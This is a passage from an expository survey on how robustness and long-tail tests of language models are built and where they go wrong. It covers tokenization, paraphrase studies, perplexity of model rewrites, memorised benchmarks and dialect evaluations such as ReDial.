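The very rare and the common sentences both averaged about 7.9 words, but the very rare ones averaged 14.0 tokens and the common ones 9.7. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better when the tokenizer doesn't split any word in the input. But the words that tokenizers leave whole are usually common ones, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of splitting from that of rarity.

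One solution is to match items by token count. White and Arase paired common and very rare items from the same pattern whose token counts differed by at most one. With this matching, the average drop in performance due to rarity rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points, so the extra tokens don't explain it. However, the matching discarded about two-thirds of the items, and the rest may not be typical.

Another solution is to change the tokens and leave the text alone. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split ordinary text into unusual pieces, such as "c" and "at" for "cat", and fed it to three chat models. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its original performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. These losses probably overstate the harm from ordinary splitting, because the models had never seen such splits in training, whereas a tokenizer splits a given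 rare word the same way each time.

Splitting also affects how well log-likelihood measures rarity. Common tokenizers build their vocabularies by adding pieces of text in ranked order until they reach a fixed size. The last pieces added and the first left out should be very similar, so *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compared pieces on either side of the cut-off. Having its own token made a piece of text about 2.7 times more probable in models with 850 million parameters, and up to 17 times more probable in models with under 100 million. Two equally common words can therefore have quite different log-likelihoods if only one has its own token.

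Whether to remove the effect of the tokenizer splitting rare words depends on what the test is meant to show. When a patient types "nitisinone", the model has to process a split word as well as a rare subject, so an estimate of how well the assistant serves that patient should include both effects. A developer choosing between a new tokenizer and more training data about rare drugs needs a separate estimate of each.

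### Difficulty

Changing an item can make it harder in ways the tester didn't intend. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 school mathematics problems and wrote 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and the paper treated the drop as a sign of weak reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers. They retested 20 open models, and only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. After they controlled for number size, four of those changes were no longer significant.

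*GSM-Symbolic* had argued that arithmetic was unlikely to explain its results, because accuracy fell much further on another set of problems that were designed to be harder but whose numbers had about as many digits. That is a good reason to look for another cause of the larger drop, but it doesn't show how much of the smaller drop on the main set came from larger numbers.

To measure the arithmetic load of a problem, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A problem containing 5, 12 and 300 scores 0.70 + 1.08 + 2.48, or 4.26. They then fitted a statistical model that estimated the effects of arithmetic load and of the new wording together, while allowing each original problem its own baseline difficulty. A version for the three-condition design would be

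$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = u_i + \beta_1 \cdot \text{edited} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{rare} + \beta_3 \cdot \text{difficulty}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer and $u_i$ is the baseline for original item $i$. The variable "edited" is 1 for both edited versions and 0 for the original, while "rare" is 1 only for the rare version. The coefficient $\beta_2$ estimates the effect of rarity among items of equal measured difficulty. The tester should choose the difficulty measure, such as the number of reasoning steps or the complexity of a database query, before seeing the results.

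An unfamiliar format can also add an extra task. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 letter puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet, and its poor results cast doubt on earlier claims that it could reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also forces a model to count along a list to find each letter's position. When they let GPT-4 run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did.

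A tester can look for such problems by testing the extra step on its own. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) did this by asking models for the next letter in an altered alphabet. A model that fails this check may fail the full puzzle even if it can reason by analogy.

### Human baselines

Hodel and West also gave their puzzles to people, mainly to confirm that the puzzles were valid. A human baseline can also confirm that the items in a tail test are valid. The tester gives people the same three versions, with each person seeing only one version of an item, and calculates how much editing and rarity each lower performance for people as well as for the model.

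Suppose the model loses 12 points between the common and rare versions. If people lose 11, the rare items are probably harder or less clear for everyone. If people lose 1, the model has a weakness that the items' general difficulty doesn't explain. Simply subtracting the human loss from the model's could remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure, because people also struggle with rare words.

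The result depends on who takes part and what they can look up. A pharmacist might find the nitisinone question easy, while someone else might need a drug reference to answer it. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough for reliable comparisons with models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how they recruited participants, how many took part, and what qualifications and resources they had. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the model's, such as access to a search engine.

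## Whether rephrasing reaches rare inputs

Many robustness tests change only how a question is worded. A language model writes several paraphrases of each question in a public benchmark. The tester then scores the model being tested on the originals and the paraphrases, and uses the change in score to measure robustness. This takes little work, because a good paraphrase keeps the original answer and nobody has to write a new one. But a paraphrase may be rarer than the original wording, equally common, or more common.

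### A test of 34 models

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, ran this test on 34 models, using about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks covering science, reading comprehension, everyday situations and academic subjects. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each question. The answer options kept their original wording and order. The models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from one with 560 million parameters to large open models such as Qwen2.5-72B.

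Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly picking one of six wordings for each question. On MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on these mixed versions. Five scored about the same on both, and one scored lower on the originals. Most models also did worse with paraphrases on the other five benchmarks.

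These counts show the direction of the change but not its size. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so scores on the mixed versions hardly vary. If a model had an even chance of answering a fifth of the questions correctly on each version, and its other answers never changed, half of the mixed versions would score within about 0.13 percentage points of the average. A drop of a few tenths of a point would then count as a decline. Lunardi and colleagues call the declines significant and plot them for each model, but they don't give an average.

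Rephrasing barely changed how the models ranked. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. A value of 0.9 means that 95% of model pairs stay in the same order. A developer who only wants to choose between models can apparently rely on the original questions, at least for ordinary wording.

On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for roughly 70–85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. However, consistency means little if the model is inaccurate. Six of the models scored between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, with almost identical results, which suggests that they picked the same option number every time. Rewording can't change the score of a model that does this, so these six may include most of the five whose scores stayed level on MMLU. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters,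 the more accurate ones were also more consistent (correlation 0.79).

Some of the decline may come from faulty paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which is awkward for a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" They also told it to complete sentence fragments. The HellaSwag benchmark asks for the best continuation of a passage, so a completed fragment might no longer fit any of the options.

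The paper's main evidence for the quality of its paraphrases is that models gave more distinct answers to a question as more wordings were added. But this number can never fall as wordings are added, whether or not the meaning changes. Average accuracy was also the same, 54%, on the first and fifth paraphrases. This shows that neither was harder than the other, but both could have drifted from the original. The paper says that manual checks are still needed.

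### When a new prompt breaks the scoring

Changing the prompt can lower a model's score even if its answers are just as good. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with five versions of the prompt on each of five benchmarks. Only one version was a simple paraphrase. The other four reordered the instructions, added three worked examples, framed the task implicitly or asked for reasoning before the answer.

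They measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy across all versions except the one that asked for reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that Lunardi and colleagues also used, the gap ranged from 4.6 points for Phi-4-mini to 56.8 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Larger models were not reliably steadier than smaller ones.

On SST-2, where a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, the DeepSeek model's spread was 91.6 points, so its worst accuracy was at most 8.4%. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score this low suggests that the scoring software couldn't read the answers.

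Karmakar and Chatterjee confirmed a fault of this kind in the version that asked for reasoning. The accuracy of five models on ARC-Challenge appeared to fall from 71–90% to 10–20%, mainly because the software read only the first character of each reply, and the replies began with words such as "Let" or "First". When they searched the same replies for a final answer, they recovered 94% of the loss on average. A tester should therefore read a sample of replies before treating a drop in accuracy as a weakness in the model.

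### Paraphrases selected to cause errors

Newer models also make mistakes on reworded questions, at least when the paraphrases come from a system trained to cause mistakes. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this, rewarding it when a judge model classified the meaning as unchanged and a small question-answering model got the reworded question wrong.

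They then tested paraphrases of questions that other models had answered correctly in the original wording. GPT-5 answered a single paraphrase wrongly 6–10% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and got at least one of five paraphrases wrong for 15–26% of questions. On the benchmark with the highest rates, GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of single paraphrases. If those failures were independent, 41% of questions would have had at least one failure in five, but only 26.0% did. This suggests that the failures are concentrated on certain questions, perhaps those that GPT-5 could only just answer.

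This is an adversarial test, so its failure rates don't estimate how often users would see failures. The test also starts from questions that the model got right once. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky, and the model would miss those questions if the tester repeated them in their original wording. Repeating the original questions would show how much of the failure rate comes from chance.

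Yu and colleagues also found that general-purpose models can stay too close to the original wording when they paraphrase. Only 3% of the paraphrases from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, counted as highly diverse, compared with 80% of those from their trained model. A tester who used Qwen3-4B to paraphrase test inputs might report that a model was robust to rewording when the wording had hardly changed.

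### Model rewrites are often more predictable than the original

Perplexity can show whether rewriting makes a text more or less expected. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) had three current models revise 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories, with an average length of 244 words. GPT-2 scored the originals and the versions produced by the prompt "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning." All three models lowered the average perplexity.

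*Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025) made a similar comparison with 500 scientific abstracts, using the prompt "Rephrase:" followed by the abstract. The scoring model was again GPT-2.

| Text | Model that rewrote it | Original perplexity | Rewrite perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal stories | GPT-5.4 | 22.8 | 17.7 |
| Personal stories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
| Personal stories | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8 | 21.8 |
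| Abstracts | LLaMA 7B | 43.0 | 18.4 |
| Abstracts | LLaDA 8B | 43.0 | 44.6 |

GPT-5.4's rewrites made each token about 29% more probable on average, while Gemini's made it only about 5% more probable. LLaDA, the exception in the table, produced rewrites that were about as predictable as the originals. It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked words throughout a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. But its rewrites also shared more wording with the originals than LLaMA's did, so LLaDA may simply have changed less.

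The models had more to tidy in the personal stories than in most texts. They corrected spelling, expanded contractions and broke up run-on sentences, all of which should make a text more predictable. In one story, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". Asking the models to "rewrite" a text instead of "improve" it changed the style about as much, but the perplexity figures are only for the "improve" prompt.

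Under the same prompt, the models increased average word length by 8.5% and used a more varied vocabulary. Longer words tend to be rarer, so a measure based on word frequency could easily rate these rewrites as less common than the originals, even though they were more predictable to GPT-2.

Rewriting may do less to make benchmark questions more predictable, because they are short and an editor has usually tidied them already. It might even replace a standard exam phrase with a slightly odd one. Van Nuenen found that rewriting changed informal Reddit posts more than recollections already written in a fairly formal style, which suggests that it would change polished questions less too.

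Lunardi and colleagues have published their questions and paraphrases, so it would be easy to test whether the paraphrases are rarer than the originals. A tester could compare the log-likelihood of each paraphrase with that of its original, both in total and per token, using a model such as the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and runs on an ordinary computer. If the paraphrases are on average at least as likely as the originals, they are no rarer under that model.

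A model's tendency to produce predictable text could also be useful in a tail test. A tester could take unusually worded queries from a user log and have a model rewrite them plainly, since logs lack plain versions of the same queries. The user's wording would be the rare version and the rewrite would be the common one. People would need to check that both versions mean the same thing.

### Repeated rewriting goes in circles

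Another idea is to paraphrase a question, then paraphrase the result, and so on until the wording is far from the original. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, tried this for 15 rounds with eight models and 1,000 English sentences. The wording tended to settle into a cycle of two versions. For example, when GPT-4o mini paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, it called the filibuster a "safeguard" in the seventh version, a "protection" in the eighth and a "safeguard" again in the ninth.

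They measured the strength of the cycle by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, scaled the count to lie between 0 and 1, and subtracted the average from 1. A perfect two-step cycle would score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.60.

Neither switching at random between four prompts nor alternating between four models broke the cycle. The perplexity of each version given the previous one also fell over the rounds, which means each version became more predictable from the one before it.

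The procedure may have encouraged the cycle, because at each round Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one for the next. A tester who kept the least probable candidate might get further from the original. Benchmark developers also usually write every paraphrase directly from the original, so their paraphrases don't go through these cycles. The experiment is mainly evidence that more rounds of ordinary paraphrasing won't lead to rare wording.

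### Keeping the rarest paraphrase

A tester who wants rare wording can instead generate many paraphrases and keep the rarest. Lu and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They had GPT-4o mini write 20 versions of each problem, ten with simpler, more common words and ten with more complex, less common ones, and kept the versions with the highest and lowest average word frequency. Three annotators then compared both with the original, and a problem stayed in the test only if all three were sure that the meanings matched.

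Models respond poorly to direct requests for rare statements, but Singh and colleagues found that asking for rare words can work. Generating many paraphrases and choosing the rarest should help further. If the rarity of paraphrases follows a bell curve, the rarest of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the rarest of 20 will be 1.87 above it. But if all 20 are close to common wording, even the rarest will be fairly ordinary.

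Lu and colleagues made similar pairs for commonsense questions and for requests where a model must choose the right software tool. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Rare wording | Common wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55 | 71.54 | 8.0 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o mini | 60.70 | 68.70 | 8.0 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.3-70B | 80.49 | 88.75 | 8.3 |
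| Commonsense | DeepSeek-V3 | 70.43 | 72.35 | 1.9 |
| Commonsense | GPT-4o mini | 67.47 | 69.74 | 2.3 |
| Commonsense | Llama-3.3-70B | 75.30 | 77.04 | 1.7 |
| Choosing a tool | DeepSeek-V3 | 61.40 | 64.04 | 2.6 |
| Choosing a tool | GPT-4o mini | 60.53 | 66.67 | 6.1 |

Every model did better with common wording on every task. Both versions in each pair are paraphrases, so editing alone can't explain the gap. The tool results are the least certain because they come from only about 114 pairs, and DeepSeek-V3's gap of 2.6 points is a difference of only three questions.

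In translation, DeepSeek-V3 did better with common wording for 99 of 100 languages on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation. This looks even stronger than the mathematics results, but the references were translations of the original sentences. A faithful translation of a strangely worded sentence should sound strange too, so it will match the reference less well. The mathematics results don't have this problem, because a number is right or wrong however the question is worded.

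### Weaknesses in the mathematics result

The absolute scores are unusually low. Models as strong as DeepSeek-V3 normally solve about 90% or more of GSM8K problems. Lu and colleagues also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and found almost no improvement above 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 67.1% of the commonly worded problems, and the 72-billion-parameter model solved 68.6%. Something other than mathematical ability was probably limiting the scores, perhaps faults in the reworded problems or software that misread answers, as in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit. If the fault affected rare versions more often, it would account for part of the gap. A score on the original wording would help locate the fault, but Lu and colleagues report mathematics scores only for the two rewordings.

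Lu and colleagues found that whenever a model solved the rare version of a problem, it also solved the common one. This means that DeepSeek-V3 solved about 59 problems only in common wording and none only in rare wording. This is surprising because, even if rare wording were harder, one would expect a model to solve a few problems only in that wording by chance.

The rare versions were harder to read. Their average reading level, by a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, was US school grade 6.35, compared with 4.36 for the common versions. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since rare words tend to have more syllables. But the rare versions also had more deeply nested grammar, so they differed in more than vocabulary.

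Lu and colleagues reply that frequency and reading level were only weakly correlated across the mathematics problems (−0.08), but that doesn't remove the two-grade difference in reading level between the two sets. Their check for translation was better. They compared only pairs whose grammar was equally deeply nested, and common wording still did better. The same check would be more informative on the mathematics problems, because scores on those don't depend on a reference wording.

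Only 738 of the 1,319 original problems, or 56%, passed the annotators' check. Dropping the rest was right, because a score on a problem whose meaning has changed doesn't measure the effect of wording. But the strangest rewordings were probably the most likely to be dropped, so the remaining problems may understate the effect of very rare wording. The rejection rate also shows that selecting rare paraphrases without human checks is risky. In one of the translation examples, a sentence about feral children who had suffered "severe child abuse or trauma" became one about "intense child exploitation or mental harm", which doesn't mean quite the same thing.

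The frequency measure that Lu and colleagues used ignores word order, so it selects for rare vocabulary, not rare constructions. It may also select a version that a language model can predict quite well, as the results on personal stories suggest. A tester could avoid this by selecting the paraphrases with the lowest likelihood relative to the plain version and reporting word frequency as a second measure.

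Lu and colleagues' table of frequency scores, as printed, doesn't confirm that the rare mathematics versions were rarer. One set in the table is labelled "machine translation" but contains 738 pairs, the number of mathematics pairs. In that set, more than half of the sentences on each side fall into the same narrow band of scores, and the side labelled high-frequency has a slightly lower average score than the side labelled low-frequency. Some labels are probably swapped.

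The eight-point gap is therefore at best weak evidence that rare vocabulary makes mathematics problems harder for models, since text that is harder to read or a scoring fault could explain some or all of it.

### Memorised benchmark questions

A model's score may drop after a question is reworded because the model had seen the original question and its answer during training. Any rewording could then lower the score by making the text less familiar, even if the new wording is more common in everyday English. In that case the original score was inflated, and the lower one is a better estimate of what the model can do.

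Lunardi and colleagues suggest that this happened in their test. Older benchmarks have had more time to enter training data, and more models tended to do better on the original wording when the benchmark was older. The correlation between a benchmark's release date and the number of such models was −0.33. But with only six benchmarks, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The reworded questions also kept their original answer options, so a model that had memorised the options could still have recognised the question.

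The simplest safeguard is to include a common rewording, as in the three-condition design. If memory is the cause, a common rewording should lower the score about as much as a rare one. Lu and colleagues' comparison includes this safeguard, but it may not be fully protected. GSM8K problems are written in simple school English, so a paraphrase in common words may be closer to the original than one in rare words, and a model could recognize it more easily. The tester can count the words each version shares with the original and compare only pairs of versions with similar counts.

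A stronger safeguard is to write new questions after the model's training has ended. The model can't have memorised them, so if rewording lowers the score as much as it did on the original benchmark, memorisation didn't cause the drop. If the drop disappears, the earlier test mostly measured the model's familiarity with the benchmark.

### Rephrasing in the two-by-two table

Rephrasing can change a question's wording but not its content. The table shows what ordinary and selected paraphrases of the two medicine questions might look like.

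| | Ibuprofen (common content) | Nitisinone (rare content) |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | Should I take ibuprofen with food? | Should I take nitisinone with food? |
| **Ordinary paraphrase** | Is it best to have ibuprofen with a meal? | Is it best to have nitisinone with a meal? |
| **Paraphrase selected for rarity** | Is a repast wanted alongside my ibuprofen? | Is a repast wanted alongside my nitisinone? |

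An ordinary paraphrase usually stays in the same cell of the original two-by-two table because its wording is still common. It tests whether a model answers nearby wordings the same way, which matters because two patients with the same question will rarely phrase it identically. Choosing rare paraphrases can move a question from common to rare wording, but only if the tester measures how rare they are and people confirm that the meaning is the same.

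Neither method can turn a question about ibuprofen into one about nitisinone, because that would change the correct answer. If a benchmark of 1,000 medicine questions covers only common drugs, writing 20 paraphrases of each question adds 20,000 questions, none of them about nitisinone.

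## Whether dialect variation reaches rare inputs

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and phrasing. Some researchers test models on standard questions rewritten in a dialect, which changes the wording more than ordinary paraphrasing does. They most often use African American Vernacular English (AAVE), also called African American English. In AAVE, "She is always studying" can become "She always be studying", where "be" marks a habit. Around 33 million people speak AAVE, according to Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*.

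### Broad categories as stand-ins for rare features

Naik, Lehman and Rosé (2022) make a general argument in *Adapting to the Long Tail* for testing on neglected categories of text. They distinguish broad dimensions, such as language, genre and topic, from specific features of language, such as negation or causal reasoning. Zipf's law implies that many specific features will be rare in any sample. Most benchmarks don't list the features they contain, so a tester can't easily work out which are missing and collect examples of each. The broad categories that benchmarks neglect are much easier to identify, and they probably contain many of the missing features.

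One example is coreference, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same thing. Most popular coreference benchmarks use English narratives, so they contain few cases of zero anaphora, in which the speaker leaves out a pronoun that the listener can infer. Zero anaphora is common in Japanese and Chinese, so a Japanese test would include many cases even if the tester had never heard of it.

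The same reasoning applies to dialect, which Badhe and colleagues include under linguistic sparsity. Speakers of AAVE may use constructions that a tester wouldn't think to list, and the standard English in most benchmarks will rarely contain them.

However, a category test gives one score for everything in the category, so a low score doesn't identify which feature caused the errors. It also covers only the features that occur in that category. A test in AAVE doesn't measure how well a model handles archaic English, legal drafting or the phrasing of recent English learners.

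### Rare in training text, common among people

A dialect is a coherent system that its speakers use every day. Sentences that are ordinary to millions of people, such as "She always be studying" or an everyday question in Swahili, may be rare in a training corpus.

Whether dialect belongs to the tail therefore depends on the population. Suppose AAVE makes up 0.5% of a model's training text and 10% of the queries to one product. These figures are invented, but a difference in this direction is plausible because people write in a dialect less than they speak it. AAVE would then be rare wording relative to the training text but one of the larger categories among the product's queries, so the developer should treat it as part of the head.

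AAVE also has its own rare inputs, such as expressions used only in one city or by one generation, and a test made of everyday AAVE sentences will include few of them.

### How Lin and colleagues built ReDial

Lin and colleagues' ReDial dataset contains 1,216 reasoning questions from seven existing benchmarks, in standard English and AAVE. Thirteen people who described themselves as proficient in AAVE rewrote them, and those who rewrote the programming questions had a background in computer science.

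The writers had to make each question sound natural while keeping its meaning. They could add or remove fillers but had to leave numbers, units, names and code unchanged. A second speaker then edited each version for naturalness. People who didn't speak AAVE checked that the essential information was still there, and GPT-4o flagged suspicious rewrites for people to review.

Lin and colleagues tested 13 models between September and December 2024. The table gives the average pass rates when they simply gave each model the question.

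| Task | Source benchmarks | Questions | Standard English | AAVE | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | HumanEval, MBPP | 314 | 63.2% | 56.3% | 6.9 |
| Logic | LogicBench, Folio | 362 | 62.2% | 56.4% | 5.8 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, SVAMP | 300 | 76.8% | 70.6% | 6.2 |
| Planning | AsyncHow | 240 | 30.2% | 21.2% | 9.0 |
| All | | 1,216 | 59.7% | 52.9% | 6.8 |

The paper's summary tables appear to swap the labels for logic and mathematics, so the labels here follow its results for the individual benchmarks.

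GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 81.0%, and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, from 89.2% to 86.6%. Lin and colleagues report a statistically significant drop for every model except Llama-3-8B, which scored just under 50% on both versions.

### Where GPT-4o and o1 lost points

Most of GPT-4o's drop came from AsyncHow. Each AsyncHow question lists the steps of a task, how long they take and which must come before others, and asks for the shortest possible total time. In one example, a person going fishing drives to a shop (10 minutes), compares poles (30), buys a pole (5) and bait (5), drives to a lake (20) and rents a boat (15). Because the pole and the bait can be bought at the same time, the answer is 80 minutes instead of the full 85.

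GPT-4o solved 78.3% of these questions in standard English and 31.2% in AAVE, or about 113 fewer questions. Across the whole dataset, it solved about 141 fewer in AAVE. These questions, a fifth of the dataset, therefore accounted for 80% of the drop. On the other 976 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its loss from AAVE shrank from 47 points to 10 on AsyncHow and from 11.6 to 4.3 overall. Without that instruction, GPT-4o may have skipped the intermediate steps more often when the question was in AAVE. Llama-3.1-70B, oddly, did better in AAVE, solving 92.0% of the GSM8K problems compared with 68.0% in standard English. With an instruction to reason, it solved 92.7% in AAVE and 86.7% in standard English.

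AAVE probably does not make arithmetic easier. The speakers had rewritten both the problems and the instructions, including the request to simplify the answer and put it between tags. The two versions may have prompted different amounts of working, which would raise some scores and lower others. Comparing reply lengths on each task would be a simple way to check.

Most of o1's loss came from LogicBench, which accounted for 19 of the net 32 questions it lost. Small changes in wording matter a great deal in logic, and Lin and colleagues note that double negatives such as "He don't take no breaks" can confuse models. In AAVE the sentence means that he takes no breaks, but a model that applies the rules of formal logic will conclude that he takes some.

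Some rewrites may also have changed the problem. In a sample Folio question, the premise "All bears in zoos are not wild" became "All bears in zoos ain't considered wild". The model must decide whether it follows that some bears are not wild. Bears that aren't considered wild could still be wild, so a model that reads the new premise literally could give an answer that is scored as wrong. One example doesn't show how common this is, but o1 lost so few questions that a dozen like this would explain much of its drop.

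### The missing rewrite in standard English

The speakers rewrote the questions only in dialect. The standard English half of ReDial is the published benchmark text with light edits, such as new function names. Comparing the two halves therefore measures the combined effect of dialect and of having a person rewrite an exam question in a conversational style.

That style differs from the original in ways that have little to do with dialect. In one programming question, the rewritten version introduces the problem with "Aight, Listen" and then talks the reader through it. It also explains why the first example returns False, which the original does not. The extra chat could distract a model, while the explanation could help it.

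ReDial lacks the control from the three-condition design, in which the same speakers would also rewrite each question in standard English, as they might put it to a colleague, with the same freedom to add fillers. The drop in score from the original questions to the control would then include the effects of informal style, mistakes and the loss of memorised benchmark wording, and any further drop on the dialect versions would be due to dialect. For example, if GPT-4o had scored 78% on the control, 5.2 points of its 11.6-point drop would be due to rewriting and 6.4 to dialect.

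Lin and colleagues also asked models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering it. This generally raised scores on both halves of ReDial, but the models still did worse on the AAVE questions with rephrasing than on the standard English questions without it. The remaining gap could come from changes that translating back can't undo, or from mistakes the models made in translating.

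### Matching by perplexity

ReDial's dialect questions contain rare wording, at least as measured by language-model perplexity. Llama-3.1-70B had an average perplexity of 9.4 on the standard questions and 17.5 on the AAVE ones. Average perplexity rose from 5.9 to 12.5 for Phi-3-Medium and from 7.1 to 15.9 for Phi-3-Mini, two smaller models from Microsoft. Ordinary paraphrases written by a model often have lower perplexity than the original, so a test built from them would probably miss the rare wording that human rewriting in dialect produces.

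Lin and colleagues then tested whether the higher perplexity explained the errors. They added typos to the standard questions, inserting, deleting and replacing characters and words until the perplexity passed that of the AAVE versions. If models failed on dialect only because the text was hard to predict, they should have failed as often on the misspelled text.

Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium did worse on AAVE than on misspelled text of similar perplexity, but Phi-3-Mini didn't. So for the two larger models, something besides perplexity made the AAVE questions harder.

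Matching by perplexity is a useful control, but it matches only an average. Raising perplexity from 9.4 to 17.5 lowers the log-likelihood of a 100-token question by about 62:

$$100 \times \ln\frac{17.5}{9.4} \approx 62$$

Typos could produce this drop in probability by making eight of 100 tokens about 2,400 times less likely each, while a dialect rewrite could produce it by making all 100 about 1.9 times less likely. The misspelled question would still contain most of the original wording, and the model might benefit from having seen that wording in training. The comparison can't separate the effect of dialect from the effect of replacing nearly all of the benchmark's wording.

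Lin and colleagues also looked for expressions associated with failure. They found that the tokens that best distinguished the AAVE questions from the standard ones were the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". "Up" appears partly because speakers rephrased the instruction to encode an answer as "wrap it up". The more of these tokens a question contained, the more GPT-4o's performance tended to drop (correlation −0.318). The correlation was weaker (−0.256) for a list of 12 well-documented AAVE words such as "finna", which means "about to". They conclude that conversational habits matter as well as the features linguists usually list.

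The difference between those correlations is small, and the type of task may explain some of it. In the paper's sample AsyncHow question, every ordering rule begins with "You gotta". If other AsyncHow questions look similar, the count of "gotta" in a question partly indicates whether it comes from AsyncHow, the task on which GPT-4o did worst. Calculating the correlation separately for each task would remove this problem.

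### Dialect text made by rule

Hiring speakers is slow and expensive, so many researchers use software instead. Multi-VALUE, a widely used package, changes standard English using grammatical rules, such as deleting "is" or replacing it with "be". Speakers of several dialects helped validate the results. Applying the same rule to the same question always gives a comparable change, and a tester can switch on one rule at a time, which is impossible with human rewriting.

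Lin and colleagues applied AAVE rules to ReDial's standard questions at four densities. Scores generally fell further as density increased, but for four of the five models they tested, even the densest version lowered scores less than the human rewrites did. They take this as evidence that rules miss much of how people use the dialect. That may be right, but rules also leave more of the original wording in place, so the missing control matters here too.

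*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini on three sets of questions, using Multi-VALUE to convert them into six dialects of English. On BoolQ, GPT-4o mini scored 87.7% in standard English, 85.8% in AAVE and 84.6% in Singaporean English. Singaporean English had the largest increase in perplexity and generally the largest drops in score.

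The headline figure, a loss of up to 20%, is much larger because it covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy on those questions starts at 100%, so it can't rise. The clearest example is Gemma-2B, which scored 34.1% on MMLU in both standard and Singaporean English but missed 21.6% of the questions in Singaporean English that it had answered correctly in standard English. Each question has four options, so many of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

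The same thing happens on a smaller scale with a better model. GPT-4o mini answered some BoolQ questions correctly in standard English but missed them in AAVE. These were 5.0% of the questions it got right in standard English, or about 4.4% of all questions. It also answered about 2.5% of all questions correctly only in AAVE, so its accuracy fell by a net 1.9 points. The net figure is the better estimate of how much worse the model works for AAVE speakers.

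When Pan and colleagues applied the dialect rules one at a time, three rules each accounted for at least 45% of the loss from the full set on the questions where that rule applied. The three rules were using "it" where standard English has "there", leaving out forms of "be" such as "is", and replacing "you" with "y'all".

This finding weakens the case for using dialect as a broad sample of rare features. If a few everyday constructions cause most of the errors, a dialect score mainly measures how well the model handles those constructions. The result may not hold for human writing, though. Multi-VALUE gives extra weight to uncommon rules to make the test harder, so its sentences don't have the mix of features that a speaker would produce.

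### Dialect text made by a model

A language model can also do the conversion. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, wrote a prompt that explained 11 grammatical features of AAVE with examples. They left out phonetic spellings such as "dat" because they wanted written AAVE. Native speakers preferred the results to those of an earlier model-based converter about three-quarters of the time, and rated them 7.97 out of 10 for realism, compared with 7.62.

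GPT-4 generated the sentences for that comparison. Exam questions are often longer and contain details that a conversion can damage. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by converting questions back to standard English, and found that 93.7% kept their meaning.

They then tested seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.0 points on social science questions from MMLU, 10.3 on humanities, 7.3 on science and engineering, and 3.8 on a separate set of logic problems. The MMLU losses are large compared with the 1.8 points Mistral-7B lost and the 2.3 points GPT-4o mini lost on Pan and colleagues' rule-based AAVE version of MMLU. But the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so the method of conversion may not explain the gap.

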